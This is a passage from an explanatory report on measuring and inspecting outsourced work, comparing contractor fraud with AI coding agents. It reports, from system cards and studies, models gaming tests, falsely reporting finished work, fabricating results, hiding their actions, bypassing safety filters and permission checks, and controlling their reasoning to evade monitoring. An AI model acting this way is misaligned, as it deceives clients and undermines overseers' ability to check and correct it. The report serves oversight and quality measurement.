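| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0 | 31.6 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3 | 3.8 |

The newer model cheated less in every comparison and responded better to the warning against cheating. On the computer tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated more often when the prompt included the warning, so a client cannot count on a warning to work with every model.

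These rates apply only to tasks that nobody can do honestly, which are presumably a small part of most queues. Suppose 100 of a client's 5,000 tickets are impossible as written, perhaps because they ask for a feature that the database does not support. At the 20% rate, the agent would falsely close 20 of them. Those 20 would be 0.4% of all tickets, but they would be among the ones where the client most needed to know something was wrong.

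Anthropic also tests how honestly its models summarise code. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, gave dishonest summaries 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026). Some of this difference may be because Sonnet is a cheaper line of models than Fable.

The improvement continued in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model was less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false if it judged the harm to be low. Vendors often write those instructions, so an honest model gives only partial protection against a dishonest vendor.

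OpenAI's models got worse over part of the same period. In July 2026 the company released GPT-5.6, whose flagship version is called Sol. In 0.251% of the coding tasks OpenAI examined from its own employees' work, or about 1 in 400, Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that this happened far more often than with GPT-5.5. The incidents included sending sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results. If a client's 5,000 tickets resembled these tasks, the client could expect about 13 such incidents, only some of which would be false completions.

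METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Sol on software tasks and found the highest rate of cheating of any publicly available model it had tested. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, Sol exploited faults in the test setup, extracted answers it was not supposed to see, and tried to hide what it had done. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks the model can complete half the time. The estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR considered none of them reliable. A client that compares agents by the number of tickets they close has the same problem, because an agent that cheats can look far more capable than it is.

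Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 in use inside the company and found that in fewer than 0.01% of outputs, the model worked around a safety filter or a broken permission control, or started a helper agent with permission checks turned off. This rate is not directly comparable with OpenAI's much higher one, because Anthropic counted single outputs and one task can involve many. If each task took 50 outputs and no task had more than one incident, 0.01% of outputs would be 0.5% of tasks, twice OpenAI's rate. The two companies also counted different kinds of misbehaviour, so we cannot tell from the figures which company's model is more trustworthy.

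The published falls for Anthropic's models range from a sixth, on impossible coding problems with an ordinary prompt, to more than nine-tenths, on code summaries, but OpenAI's rate rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6. A client should therefore not assume that a newer version is more honest, and should recheck its own tickets after every change of model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic was still testing for reward hacking with its newest model in November.

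### Different causes, similar records

If the government's account is right, USIS skipped reviews because each released case brought in money. A model earns no money, but training reinforces whatever behaviour scored well. If the score depends only on whether the tests pass, code that special-cases the tests scores as well as a real repair, and the model becomes more likely to write such code again. Models can also reason explicitly about how a developer will grade or reward them, which OpenAI calls metagaming. METR concluded in August 2026 that agents in one OpenAI evaluation seemed to be driven mainly by learning how it was scored.

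Serco's employees do not fit the revenue explanation well either, because they had no bonus to gain and the trust's payments did not depend on the figures they changed. Outsiders do not know why they did it, but they may have feared criticism or grown used to treating green as the goal. People, like AI agents, sometimes improve a score even when doing so earns them nothing.

A supplier protecting its revenue and a model repeating a habit can produce the same record, because doing the work and reporting it are separate actions, and reporting takes much less effort. A USIS employee could mark thousands of reports "Review Complete" with a program, and an agent can write "all tests pass" in a fraction of a second. If the client pays for that entry, or a training process rewards it, the supplier or model can get the payment or reward without doing the work. The client then sees a completed ticket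 with no sign of the steps that should have come before it.

Concealment does not reliably distinguish a contractor's false reports from a model's. USIS allegedly stopped dumping during audits and kept returned cases out of its logs, which suggests that the people involved knew they were doing wrong. But METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol try to hide what it had done. Contractors and models differ more clearly in what changes their behaviour. A contractor that cheats for money should stop when cheating no longer pays, whereas a model may change when its instructions do, as Mythos Preview did, or only when the vendor retrains it.

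Missing work is often easier to find with an agent than with a contractor, because the software that runs the agent can log every file it opens and every command it executes. If the agent reports that it ran the tests but the log contains no test command, the report is wrong. If a ticket asked only for a repair and the agent also changed an existing test, somebody should read that change. If a name used in a test, such as O'Brien, appears in the program itself, the agent has probably written code that handles only that test case.

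The log has to come from the surrounding software, not from the agent's own summary, for the same reason that the drivers' logs were useful in Cornwall. The agent's written reasoning is a weaker substitute for such a log. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected, which it considers weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

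### Ruling out honest error

Most tickets that look suspicious may still have been properly completed. Suppose an agent falsely completes 10 tickets in 1,000, and 9 of those 10 have no test run in the log. Suppose a logging fault also loses the test run for 4% of the properly completed tickets, or about 40. The client would find 49 tickets with no test run, but only 9 of them (18%) would be false completions. If it accused the supplier over all 49, most of the accusations would be wrong. Repairing the logging fault first would take little effort, and most of the tickets still missing a test run would then be false completions.

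Serco's data contained honest errors as well as improper changes. The National Audit Office noticed that in 2011 Serco's figures for abandoned calls kept changing slightly from one monthly report to the next. A spreadsheet mistake caused these suspicious-looking changes. The auditors also sampled 80 cases and found one altered entry, a call that staff had first classed as an emergency and later found to be routine.

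A client can usually check an innocent explanation by looking for something else that would be true if it were correct. USIS told OPM that software problems explained the reports that appeared unopened. A general software fault should have affected reviewers about equally, but four people accounted for thousands of releases. The fault should also have continued while auditors were in the building. OPM could have tested the explanation by having USIS reviewers process a few reports while its own staff checked whether the system recorded them as unopened.

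The direction of the errors is also informative, since honest mistakes should sometimes hurt the supplier. Some of Serco's did. In April 2012, for example, it reported 86.2% on one triage measure when the true figure was 88.1%. But errors can all favour the supplier without anybody lying, if it looks only for the mistakes that hurt it. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates health services in England, learned that a Serco manager reviewed only the calls recorded as missing their target, to see whether any had met it. Nobody looked for calls that the system had wrongly counted as successes, and the regulator found two in a small sample.

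A client can often rerun a ticket to check whether an agent's false report was a mistake. Suppose the agent reports that all the tests passed, but the log shows that it ran the test command in the wrong folder, where it found no tests and ended without an error. The agent may have misread the result. The client can change the command so that it fails when it finds no tests, restore the old code and run the ticket several times. If the agent now runs the tests properly, the original report was probably a mistake. If it deletes a failing test instead, a better error message is not enough to fix the problem.

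A supplier that chose not to check a report should not be excused on the grounds of honest error. Under the False Claims Act, a company acts "knowingly" if it deliberately ignores the truth or recklessly disregards it, and the government need not prove a specific intent to defraud. If a supplier learns that its agent often reports tests the agent never ran, and keeps passing those reports to the client, it can no longer call them honest mistakes.

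## Measuring the defects that acceptance checks miss

A supplier can report its work honestly and still deliver faults that nobody notices. An acceptance check is the test or review that a ticket must pass before the client closes or pays for it. A fault that gets past this check is an escaped defect, whether or not anyone finds it later. For example, a fix for the apostrophe bug might pass the client's test on the invoice screen but break the refund screen.

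The share of tickets that pass the check is a poor measure of these faults. Suppose a supplier finishes 100 tickets, 80 sound and 20 faulty. The check wrongly rejects 8 of the sound tickets and wrongly accepts 10 of the faulty ones. It therefore accepts 82 tickets, very close to the 80 that are sound, even though 18 of its results are wrong and about one in eight of the accepted tickets is faulty.

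To find out how often acceptance checks miss defects, a client can have experts re-examine a sample of tickets without knowing who did the work. It can also follow tickets for some months after closing them. Both methods need a baseline from work the supplier did not do, because the client's own staff make mistakes too.

### Recording a baseline before the handover

Aron and Singh advise firms to measure work in-house before moving it. The firm with the invoicing program could do this with its last 300 bug tickets. For each one, it could record whether anyone reopened the ticket within 90 days, whether the repair caused a later fault, and whether it led to a complaint or a correction for a customer. Customer records can reveal faults that nobody reports as bugs. For example, if a repair deletes the apostrophe from O'Brien's name, the ticket may stay closed while the accountant matches O'Brien's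 payments by hand every month.

The baseline has to cover the same kind of work that the supplier will do. Suppose the firm's staff leave escaped defects in 5% of easy tickets and 15% of hard ones. The firm hands over the easy tickets, and the supplier leaves escaped defects in 8% of them. Defects in easy tickets have become more common, but a manager who compares the two teams after the handover sees 8% for the supplier and 15% for the staff, and wrongly concludes that the supplier is more careful. Statisticians call this selection bias. It arises here because the client chose to hand over only the easy tickets, which left the staff with the hard ones.

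A baseline can also go out of date. If the program is getting harder to maintain, defects would have risen even without a supplier. The firm can allow for this by keeping a random share of the easy tickets in-house. If its own staff's rate on those tickets rises from 5 to 6 defects per 100 while the supplier's rate is 8, the supplier accounts for about two of the three extra defects per 100 tickets.

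### Outsourced call centres and customer satisfaction

Researchers who study outsourcing usually have no such random split and must work with the choices firms made. Their results are mixed, and the lack of a random split is one reason to be cautious about them.

*How Does Customer Service Offshoring Impact Customer Satisfaction?* (Whitaker, Krishnan and colleagues, 2019) used customer surveys to look for hidden losses. The American Customer Satisfaction Index interviews 250 customers of each company every year and scores the company from 0 to 100. The researchers had scores for 150 North American firms and business units between 1998 and 2006. Firms did not have to disclose what they outsourced, so one researcher went through more than 60,000 news articles to find out.

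Customer satisfaction was 1.25 points lower when a firm outsourced its call centre or email support to another country, after the researchers adjusted for size, industry and year. It was 0.62 points lower when the firm outsourced within North America, although this estimate is only weakly significant. Customers also rated the quality of the firm's products and services lower, by 0.85 points when the support was outsourced abroad and 0.66 points when it was outsourced within North America. Whitaker and colleagues conclude that customers may dislike dealing with an outside company more than they dislike the foreign location, perhaps because the outside company's staff know less about the products.

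Offshore call centres that firms owned themselves would be the best test of this explanation. Firms with such centres had no significant fall in satisfaction, but there were only four of them. Among manufacturers alone, owning an offshore centre was associated with lower perceived quality. Satisfaction fell twice as much with offshore outsourcing as with domestic outsourcing, so distance may also matter. Firms that outsourced their call centres may also have been cutting other spending that customers cared about. The study is reasonable evidence that outsourcing customer service is associated with slightly lower customer satisfaction, but weaker evidence about why.

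Distance between developers mattered little inside Microsoft, where they all worked for the same company. Bird, Devanbu and colleagues (2009), in *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?*, counted the failures in more than 3,000 Windows Vista program files during the six months after release. Some files came from teams in a single building and others from teams spread across continents. Files from distributed teams had about 9% more failures, but most of this difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the number of developers. Files from distributed teams were not noticeably simpler, so Microsoft does not seem to have kept the hard work in one place.

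The adjustment may hide part of the effect of distance if spreading work across sites requires more developers. Microsoft also took several steps to make distance easier to manage. Its sites used the same tools and release dates, some developers on different continents had the same manager, and experienced engineers moved from the United States to India at the start of the project. Bird and colleagues write that they have no reason to expect the same result from an outsourced project.

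How the work was organised seems to have mattered more than where it was done. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili found that measures of how Microsoft had divided the work among its organisational units predicted which parts of Vista would fail. This fits the idea that crossing a boundary between organisations causes problems, though neither Vista study included an outside supplier.

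Elia, Caniato and colleagues, in *Governance Choice in Global Sourcing of Services*, used a 2009 survey to compare 87 offshore service projects run by outside suppliers with 45 run by clients' own foreign subsidiaries. Managers rated each project's quality from 1 to 5 against what they had expected. Outsourced projects scored clearly lower at first. The researchers then estimated which kinds of project firms tended to outsource, and used the result to correct for unmeasured differences between the two groups. The estimated quality gap shrank by almost two-thirds and was no longer statistically significant, though the sample was too small to rule out a real gap.

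Firms in the survey tended to keep complex work in their own subsidiaries. When a firm outsourced a project that the statistical model predicted it would keep, quality was significantly lower, while the effect on cost savings was weaker. Firms that kept work the model predicted they would outsource had no measurable loss. This supports the earlier advice to keep tickets that are hard to codify or inspect, but only weakly, because only 8 of the 121 projects with quality ratings were outsourced against the model's prediction.

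### Blind review of AI-written code

Expert reviewers can judge work directly, without waiting for customers to complain. METR used this approach in a study, published in March 2026, of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. Each problem comes with automated tests that check whether a proposed change solves it, and METR wanted to know whether changes that pass are good enough for the projects to use.

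METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, of which 265 had passed the automated tests, and 47 changes by people, all of which the projects had accepted. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each change. They said whether they would merge each one into the project's main code or ask for more work, and gave their main reason.

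The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. After METR adjusted for this, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below their automated test scores, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests.

Maintainers rejected some changes for style or for ignoring the project's conventions. More seriously, they rejected others because they did not solve the reported problem or broke other code. To check whether the maintainers were being too strict, METR also asked them how close each change was to being acceptable. They rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to acceptable. When METR applied that more lenient standard to every change, the models still scored about half as well as they did on the automated tests.

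METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests because it had not asked the agents to write any. The study therefore doesn't count omissions like the regression test that the programmer skipped in this report's first example. A client that wants such tests would need to have its reviewers check for them.

Other features of the study also limit what a client can conclude from it. Each agent had one attempt and could not revise its work after feedback, while the human changes had already been through review. The changes were small, and the human versions averaged about 17 lines. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the old human changes. METR therefore does not claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code, and suggests that better instructions could solve many of the problems.

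The 24-point figure is a poor estimate for an agent that a client might buy today, because the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several generations of better models have appeared since. The models' test scores rose about 10 points a year faster than their acceptance rates, so the gap may be widening, but this trend depended heavily on which models METR included. The client can use the same method on its own tickets, with its own staff as reviewers.

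A blind review would need to remove names, automatic signatures and anything else that identifies the author. Reviewers may still recognise an agent's style, so the client can ask them to guess who wrote each change. If half the sample came from the agent and the reviewers guess correctly 90% of the time, the review is not really blind.

### Adjusting for strict reviewers

METR adjusted its figures because reviewers turn down good work too. Suppose they would merge 34% of a model's changes. Dividing by the rate for human changes gives

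34% ÷ 68% = 50%.

This is the true share of acceptable changes if reviewers approve 68% of acceptable changes, whoever wrote them, and never approve a bad one. Real reviewers sometimes do approve bad changes. Let *a* be the share of the model's changes that reviewers approve, *h* the share of acceptable changes that they approve, and *f* the share of bad changes that they approve. If *s* is the share of the model's changes that are really acceptable, then

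a = h × s + f × (1 − s), and so s = (a − f) ÷ (h − f).

When *f* is zero, this gives the same 50%. If reviewers approve 10% of bad changes, the result falls to (34 − 10) ÷ (68 − 10), or 41%. A client can estimate *f* by adding a few changes with known faults to the sample and measuring what share of them the reviewers approve.

The baseline is also uncertain because it rests on only 47 human changes. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 55% and 81%, which would put the adjusted score between 42% and 62%. METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty. A client that reviews hundreds of agent tickets but only a handful of its own would have the same problem.

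### Tests that reject sound work

Acceptance checks can also be too strict. Suppose the client's test for the apostrophe bug requires the program to call a function named "clean_name". An agent that fixes the bug properly but gives its function another name will fail. If the client counts every failed test as poor work, it will blame the agent for a fault in the test.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports many errors of this kind in SWE-Bench Pro, a set of harder programming tasks that OpenAI had earlier recommended to other developers. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined these in detail, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Five experienced engineers separately reviewed each task and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and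 has withdrawn its recommendation.

Some tests demanded details that the task never mentioned, so they rejected working code. Some task descriptions left out requirements that the hidden tests enforced, or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests checked too little and accepted incomplete work, which can happen even when the agent isn't deliberately gaming them. The engineers considered these lenient tests the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, but the AI-assisted review found them in only 4.1%. A client that uses AI to check its tests may therefore miss some weak ones.

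Flawed tasks do not necessarily lower an agent's overall score. The best score on the public tasks was 80.3%, although only about 70% of the tasks were sound. The agent with that score must therefore have passed some of the broken tasks, either because the tests were too weak or because it met the hidden tests' unstated requirements. Adding or subtracting 30 points would therefore not correct the score.

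Wrongful rejection seemed rare in METR's study. The maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the automated tests, covering 27 problems, and found acceptable work for only one problem. But people had already screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests, which few firms do with their own, so firms may wrongly reject more work. A client should therefore include some rejected tickets in its blind review. Accepted tickets alone let it estimate how much faulty work gets through, but not how much good work it sends back.

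### What happens to agents' code after a merge

Open-source projects keep public records of every change, so researchers can see what happens to agents' code after a project accepts it. Acceptance is often a weak check. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites research showing that most AI-written changes receive no human review, and that being merged is a poor guide to the code's later quality.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for later repairs to changes made by five coding agents. For 22.9% of the changes, a bug fix altered one of the same files within 30 days of the merge. The researchers checked these pairs using human reviewers and an AI judge that agreed well with them, and found that only 4.5% of all the changes had a fix that repaired the change itself. A client that counts every later bug fix to the same file as an escaped defect could therefore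 overstate the number of escaped defects about fivefold.

Over the same period, verified fixes followed 3.7% of agents' changes and 2.3% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a plausible range of 1.10 to 2.39. Half of the fixes in the 30-day window came in the first week. The study covered only those 30 days and could not count faults that nobody had found, so it doesn't show that most faults appear quickly.

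*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed individual lines of code in 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Developers changed or deleted agents' lines at about the same rate as human lines, but after 180 days bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agents' lines, compared with 2.7% of human lines. A security scanner also gave 1.51 times as many serious warnings per line for agents' code as for human code. A client that measured only total rework would have missed both differences.

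Agents' code needed more rework relative to human code in projects that merged more changes without review. The relative rate was about 6% higher for every extra 10 percentage points of unreviewed changes. Review may catch faults, but projects that skip it may also differ in other ways. Xia and Miller also cite work by He and colleagues on 807 projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor. Those projects moved faster for a while, but their code became persistently more complex and eventually slowed them down.

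The agent's maker may matter more than whether the author is an AI or a person. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, looked for signs that developers had undone a change within 90 days:

| Author of the change | Undone within 90 days (%) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1 |
| Claude Code | 10.5 |
| Cursor | 11.4 |
| People | 11.5 |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5 |
| Devin | 14.5 |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people. These figures are rough. Kraishan identified reversals by the wording of later updates to the file that each change had altered most, so the count could include updates that undid somebody else's work on the same file. Most of the agents' changes also came from projects outside the human comparison group. Codex may have had a low rate because its users gave it easier tasks.

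Kraishan found suspicious security patterns in 2.9% of agents' changes and 4.6% of people's. This seems to contradict Xia and Miller, but the two studies measured different things. Kraishan counted the changes that contained at least one of a short list of patterns, such as passwords written into the code. Xia and Miller counted warnings per line from a general security scanner. The studies also covered different projects and periods, so a client cannot conclude from either one that its own agent is safe or unsafe.

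### How the method of counting changes the result

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested how much such choices matter. They took 2,802 merged changes from 215 projects and ran 88 analyses of how long the code lasted, 44 for Devin and 44 for agents that people supervise more closely, mostly GitHub Copilot. The supervised agents' code lasted longer than human code in 24 of their 44 analyses and less time in one, with no clear difference in the other 19. For Devin, 40 of the 44 analyses showed no clear difference.

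The result for Devin depended heavily on whether lines or changes were counted equally. In a comparison across projects, developers altered Devin's code at a rate about 10% below that of human code when every line counted equally, but 19% above it when every change did. A single change contained 41.7% of all of Devin's lines, and developers altered almost none of them, which greatly lowered the rate by line. Neither difference was clear once the researchers accounted for the tendency of lines in the same project to be altered or left alone together.

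Rahman and colleagues also applied other researchers' methods to their own data. Agents' code received fewer bug fixes than human code when they sorted later edits mainly by keywords, but more when they used language models to read the edits, as Xia and Miller had found. Neither difference was statistically significant. The evidence that agents' code needs more bug fixes is therefore suggestive, but not strong enough for a client to plan around a precise figure such as 49%.

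Estimates of who repairs agents' code depend on what researchers count. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' changes came from the agent that made the change. Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of all later edits to agents' code. Both can be true because most edits add features or adapt the code rather than repair faults. A client that wants to know how much time its employees spend on agents' mistakes should count repairs separately from other edits, and record who found each fault and who checked the repair.

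Most of this field evidence concerns agents from late 2024 to mid-2025, and none of it comes from randomly assigned work. Some of the "human" code was probably written with AI help, which would make the differences look smaller. The studies are more useful for showing a client how to measure defects than for predicting how many its own agent will leave.

The client should decide what to count, how long to track the work and what qualifies as a repair before it looks at the results. Suppose an agent closes 99 small tickets of 10 lines each and one large ticket that adds 10,000 lines of standard code. If 33 of the small tickets later need to be repaired in full, the faults affect about 3% of the agent's lines but 33% of its tickets. The share of tickets is the better measure of the client's loss, because the client pays for the work and deals with its customers ticket by ticket.

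## Deciding how much finished work to inspect

The inspection rate is the share of finished tickets that a client examines. A client may inspect to catch faulty tickets before they do harm, which works only for the tickets it examines. It may also inspect to deter quality shading. Deterrence can improve every ticket, including unexamined ones, but only if the supplier knows about the inspections and loses something when they find poor work. The two purposes can call for very different inspection rates.

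### Catching faulty tickets

Suppose a supplier closes 1,000 tickets a month and 5% of them are faulty. If the client picks n tickets at random, the chance that none are faulty is about 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% when n reaches 59, so a client who picks 59 tickets has a 95% chance of picking at least one faulty one.

That sum assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they miss half, each check has only a 2.5% chance of finding one, and the client needs 119. In general, if a share d of tickets is faulty and reviewers catch a share c of the faults they look at, the client needs

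n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − d × c).

The number of checks needed barely depends on the total number of tickets, unless that total is small. Fifty-nine checks are about 6% of 1,000 tickets but less than 0.1% of 100,000, so a small firm needs to inspect a much larger share of its tickets than a large one to learn the same thing.

Finding no faults in a sample is weak evidence that the rest of the work has none. If 1% of tickets were faulty, a random check of 59 would miss all the faulty ones more than half the time.

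Random checks also remove few faults. If the client inspects 100 of the 1,000 tickets and catches half of the faults in them, it can expect to catch two or three of the 50 faulty tickets. To remove faults, the client should inspect every ticket of any kind for which a check prevents more expected loss than it costs, such as changes to the code that takes payments. It still needs some random checks of the other tickets, because a supplier can learn which tickets the client inspects and neglect the rest, as USIS allegedly did.

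### A company that hid some of its checks

*Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) reports an experiment that separated catching cheating from deterring it. A company with 16 call sites employed people to phone potential donors and ask them to pledge money to charities. It paid bonuses on pledges before the money arrived, so a worker could gain by inventing them. To prevent this, the company called back some of the donors, deducted any pledges that failed this check from the worker's bonus, and reported them to the worker and supervisor each week. Each callback cost as much as the original call, and the chief executive wanted to make as few as necessary.

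The company had already cut callbacks at every site from 25% of pledges to 15% and then 10%. It now cut them to 5% at 12 sites. At the other four, it raised them to 25% but reported only some of the results, so workers at different sites saw a rate of 0%, 2%, 5% or 10%. This let the company measure cheating equally well at all four sites while varying the visible risk of getting caught. Neither the workers nor their supervisors knew about the experiment.

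The researchers counted a pledge as suspicious if the phone number was disconnected, or if the person denied pledging or said they had only wanted information. On average there were about 2.1 suspicious pledges for every 100 that the callbacks verified.

| Visible callback rate | Extra suspicious pledges per 100 verified, compared with a 25% rate |
|---|---|
| 15% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.2 |
| 5% | 1.9 |
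| 2% | 0.6 |
| 0% | 3.1 |

Suspicious pledges rose most when workers saw no callbacks. The pattern at low rates is less clear, since cheating was apparently worse at 5% than at 2%. The 15% figure comes from weeks when the company changed the rate at every site at once, so it may also reflect other changes at the time. The results are good evidence against letting visible checks disappear, but they don't identify an ideal rate.

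Workers can also spot a complete absence of checks more easily than a low rate of checks. At a 10% callback rate, a worker who invents a few pledges will sometimes have a week without deductions. If three colleagues all have such a week and tell each other, they have reason to suspect that nobody is checking.

Many workers did not take advantage of the drop in visible callbacks. At the site with no visible callbacks, 16 of 39 surveyed workers had more suspicious pledges in the week after they could first have noticed the change. That count may overstate the response, because 9 of 27 workers at the site where the visible rate stayed at 10% also had more. In a typical week of the experiment, the median worker had almost no suspicious pledges, while a worker near the top of the range had several.

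Workers who thought the company treated them well responded less to getting away with a suspicious pledge. The threat of dismissal seems to explain less, because workers who expected difficulty finding an equivalent job responded more strongly than those who did not. Nagin and colleagues suggest that some of the workers who expected difficulty may have had trouble controlling impulses, but call this speculative.

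These workers were employees, and each decided alone whether to cheat. In an outsourcing firm, a manager can tell the whole staff to skip a step, so a supplier's workers could respond more uniformly to fewer checks. A client should still record inspection results by worker where it can, because an average may hide a few people who cause most of the problems.

### How large the penalty has to be

Skipping the hidden work on the apostrophe bug saves the supplier $80. If the client inspects 10% of tickets and its reviewers notice half of the skipped work, the supplier has a 1 in 20 chance of getting caught. The penalty must exceed $80 ÷ 0.05, or $1,600, before skipping the work stops paying. More inspection or better reviewers would bring it down:

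| Inspection rate | Penalty if reviewers notice half | Penalty if reviewers notice 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3,200 | $1,778 |
| 10% | $1,600 | $889 |
| 20% | $800 | $444 |
| 50% | $320 | $178 |
| 100% | $160 | $89 |

If the supplier won't accept a penalty above the ticket's $300 price, the client must inspect at least 54% of tickets with the weaker reviewers or 30% with the better ones.

Large fines also hurt honest suppliers, because reviewers make mistakes. For this reason, the fundraising company avoided heavy punishment for a few suspicious pledges and reserved dismissal for workers with unusually many. A client can treat a supplier similarly. If the supplier skips the hidden work on all 1,000 tickets, inspecting 100 should reveal about 50 cases, too many to blame on bad luck. The prospect of losing the contract may then deter the supplier even without a fine. It is less likely to deter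 the supplier from skipping the work on 20 tickets, since the client would expect to catch only one.

The supplier also has to believe that the client will act. In *Offshore & Onshore contracts*, Sheopuri and Zemel model a buyer who can see what share of the goods is faulty but must pay to enforce the contract, for example by hiring a third party or starting a legal dispute. Suppose each ticket costs $300, enforcement costs the equivalent of $15 a ticket, and the remedy is a refund for faulty tickets. The refunds exceed the cost of enforcement only if more than 5% of tickets are faulty, so the supplier can safely leave almost 5% faulty. At a price of $500, the threshold falls to 3%. This helps explain one of their more surprising results, that a buyer sometimes gains by paying a higher price.

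### Who pays the inspector

Inspectors can shade quality too. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied pollution audits in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The law required certain factories to hire private auditors, and each factory chose and paid its own. An audit often cost less than taking the pollution measurements would have, which suggests that some auditors never took them. According to the study, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59%.

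The organisers put a random half of the experiment's 473 plants under a new auditing system. They assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. A technical agency then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

In the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the standard. The new system cut such false reports by 80%, and the plants reduced their pollution. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest people. But the experiment introduced all four changes together, so it cannot show how much the source of payment mattered by itself.

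An AI vendor that judges whether its own agent has resolved a ticket has a similar conflict of interest. The client can avoid this conflict by choosing and paying the reviewers itself. The client can also have a second reviewer repeat a random fifth of the inspections, which would add only 20 checks to a sample of 100.

### Watching work in progress

A client can also look at work before the supplier finishes it. Liu (2006), in *Offshore outsourcing of services*, found that real-time monitoring by the client improved quality far more than monitoring by the supplier, and that the difference was greater for work that was harder to codify. Aron and Liu (2009) report the same result in *Improving Work Performance of Services Delivered Off-Shore*.

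One plausible reason is that a supplier's supervisor works for the company that profits from skipped effort, much as Gujarat's auditors depended on the plants they audited. Another is that the client knows more about what it wants, which matters most when nobody has written down all the rules. But the clients were not randomly assigned to monitor, so those that did may have been better organised or more committed to the work.

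Aron and Liu also found that the contract terms then in use failed to align the two sides' incentives. In a later study, Liu and Aron found that payments tied to quality were generally associated with higher quality. The difference may come from the contracts or the data they studied. Neither result suggests that a client can rely on a penalty clause instead of inspecting the work.

### What inspection can do with an AI agent

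A program can search an agent's logs much faster than a person can read them. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation records after some of its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company also scanned 481 million transcripts for models that had reached the open internet. One person reading a transcript a minute, 2,000 hours a year, would take about 4,000 years to finish them.

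Repeating the work is also cheap. If an agent uses $2 of computing on the apostrophe ticket, the client can run the ticket again for another $2, whereas a second programmer would need five hours and cost $200. The client can then inspect the places where the two results differ. Matching results are less informative, because the agent may have made the same mistake both times.

Deterrence works less well on an AI agent, because an agent that starts ticket 500 doesn't know that the client found a fault in ticket 400 unless somebody puts this in its instructions or memory. The client could add a warning that a person will check the work, but Anthropic's tests with impossible tasks showed that a warning can reduce cheating in one model and fail in another. If the agent can't tell whether the warning is true, the warning has the same effect whether or not anybody inspects the work.

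Inspection can change an agent's later work if the developer uses the results in training. After finding several unintended actions by its models, Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such actions less likely, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A single client's complaints will rarely change how a developer trains its models, but the client can make the vendor's revenue depend on the inspection results.

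In the earlier example, a vendor saved $0.25 per conversation by using a cheaper model. If the buyer inspects 10% of conversations and catches half of the shading in them, deterring this would take a penalty of more than $5, about five times the vendor's price of $0.99. If an automated check examined every conversation and still caught half, a penalty of $0.50 would be enough. The vendor is more likely to accept the smaller penalty, provided the check seldom penalises good answers.

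### Errors that every copy makes

Twenty copies of one model with the same instructions are likely to share many habits and misunderstandings, whereas 20 programmers each have their own. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 tickets involve refunds in a foreign currency, and the agent uses the wrong day's exchange rate in all 10. A random sample of 59 tickets would miss all of them about 54% of the time.

The client could instead sort its tickets into 30 kinds and check two of each. These 60 checks are certain to include a foreign refund if the client has treated those as a separate kind. Once a reviewer notices the mistake, the client can search for the remaining foreign refunds and correct them all. If a human team had done the work, the client would have less reason to expect the same mistake in the other refunds.

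Shared errors also weaken AI review. Two independent reviewers who each miss half of the faults would together miss a quarter. If both are copies of one model and overlook the same faults, they still miss half. The client should therefore have a different model or a person review the agent's work, and test the reviewers on known faults to see whether they miss different ones.

### When old samples stop applying

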